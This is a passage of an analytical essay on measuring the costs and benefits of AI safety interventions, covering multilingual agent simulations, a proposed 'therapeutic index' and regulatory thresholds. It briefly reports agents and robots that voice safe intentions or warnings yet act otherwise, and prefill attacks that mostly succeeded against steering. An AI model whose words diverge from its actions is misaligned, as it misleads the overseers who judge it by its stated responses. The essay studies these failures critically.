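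Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, again with Llama. When all the agents received the instruction, the pathology index fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight. Across all doses, however, the trend in the languages where it rose was too small to distinguish from zero. The two groups differed in how much private monologue the instruction produced, but not significantly in sexual content or protective speech.

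The statement that "there is no safe dose" is based on a second score, the dissociation index, which adds private monologue and protective speech and subtracts sexual content. Fukui intended it to identify agents that say the right things without acting on them, as some offenders do in treatment. The index rose with the dose in 15 of the 16 languages, and Fukui found no threshold below which the rise disappeared.

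The instruction asks for protective speech, so an agent that follows it scores worse on the dissociation index. Suppose protective speech rises by one standard deviation, sexual content falls by one, and private monologue stays the same. The pathology index then improves by 2 points, and the dissociation index worsens by 2. By this measure, an instruction that worked perfectly would have no safe dose either.

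Data on low doses are also sparse. The lowest nonzero dose in the 16-language study was 30%, and Fukui notes that pooling the languages could hide a threshold in any one of them. Even if harm were proportional to dose, a small enough dose would do very little harm, which some people would call safe.

Fukui's dose also differs from the strength of steering or unlearning. Each agent receives the whole instruction or none of it, so the dose is more like the vaccinated share of a population than the amount of a drug in one patient. The simulation is therefore little help in deciding how strongly to steer a single model. But the Llama results differed so much between English and Japanese that developers have reason to test safety instructions in every language their users speak.

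### Dividing benefit by cost

Failure-First, a research project that also sells related services, uses Fukui's Japanese result in its "therapeutic index of AI safety". The index is mainly for robots and other systems that act in the physical world:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{physical harm that the intervention prevents}}{\text{harm that the intervention causes}}$$

The harms in the denominator include false confidence, such as when a company installs fewer physical safeguards because its robot passed a test of its verbal responses. They also include cases where a robot warns about a dangerous action but carries it out anyway. Both are good reasons to measure a robot's actions as well as its verbal responses.

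The index divides benefit by damage, so it changes with the dose, whereas a therapeutic index is a ratio of two doses. In the two theories of steering, the benefit of a small dose is proportional to the dose and the damage is proportional to its square. Halving a small dose therefore doubles the index, and the highest score would go to an intervention too weak to be useful.

A ratio also doesn't measure scale. An intervention that prevents 100 injuries and causes 50 has an index of 2, while one that prevents a single injury and causes 0.1 on average has an index of 10. Yet the first prevents 50 injuries on balance, compared with 0.9 for the second.

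Failure-First describes its values as illustrative and says that nobody can yet calculate the index rigorously. It gives 0.3 to 1.5 for the safety training of robots, 0.2 to 0.8 for certifying robots through adversarial testing, and far above 1 for ordinary chatbots. Its value for groups of Japanese-speaking agents is negative, which is impossible for a ratio of doses. It is negative because Failure-First treats Fukui's result as a negative benefit, and it also counts the same result as a harm.

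### How much damage is acceptable?

Many people with cancer accept a drug that makes them vomit and lose their hair, but few would take it for a headache. The drug's damage curve is the same in both cases, but untreated cancer does more harm than an untreated headache.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day, and an intervention makes it wrong on an extra 2% of them, or 20,000 a day. Many people would accept that loss if the intervention stopped the chatbot from helping someone start a pandemic, but almost nobody would if it only made the chatbot's replies less wordy. Someone has to decide how many extra wrong answers to accept for a given reduction in the risk of a pandemic, and they can't do that just by measuring the model.

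Higher stakes don't always widen the window, because they can raise the minimum dose that works well enough as well as the maximum dose whose damage is acceptable. A developer who wants less wordy replies may be satisfied if 60% of them become shorter, which might take only a small dose. Preventing help with a biological weapon may require a success rate far above 95%, and so a larger dose, since one failure could be enough to cause serious harm.

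High stakes also can't justify an intervention that doesn't reduce the risk. For example, most prefill attacks still succeeded against the strongest steering that Stickland and colleagues tested. An attacker who failed could try again, so the steering would provide very little protection against a catastrophe, even if it reduced capability only slightly.

An AI safety intervention may harm different people from those it benefits. A patient usually experiences both the benefit and the side effects of a drug, and can refuse it. When a developer steers a chatbot away from dangerous requests, its users get worse answers while the public is protected. Users can't decide for everyone else how much damage that protection justifies, and the developer has commercial reasons to set the limit in its own favour.

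Regulators could set the limit instead. Failure-First suggests that they approve interventions with an index of at least 5 without special monitoring and reject those below 1 for use in robots. But it says regulators would have to set the actual thresholds using deployment data that don't exist yet. Any single threshold would apply the same limit to a matter of style and a catastrophic risk. If developers published their full curves, a hospital, a school and a regulator could each apply a different limit to the same measurements.
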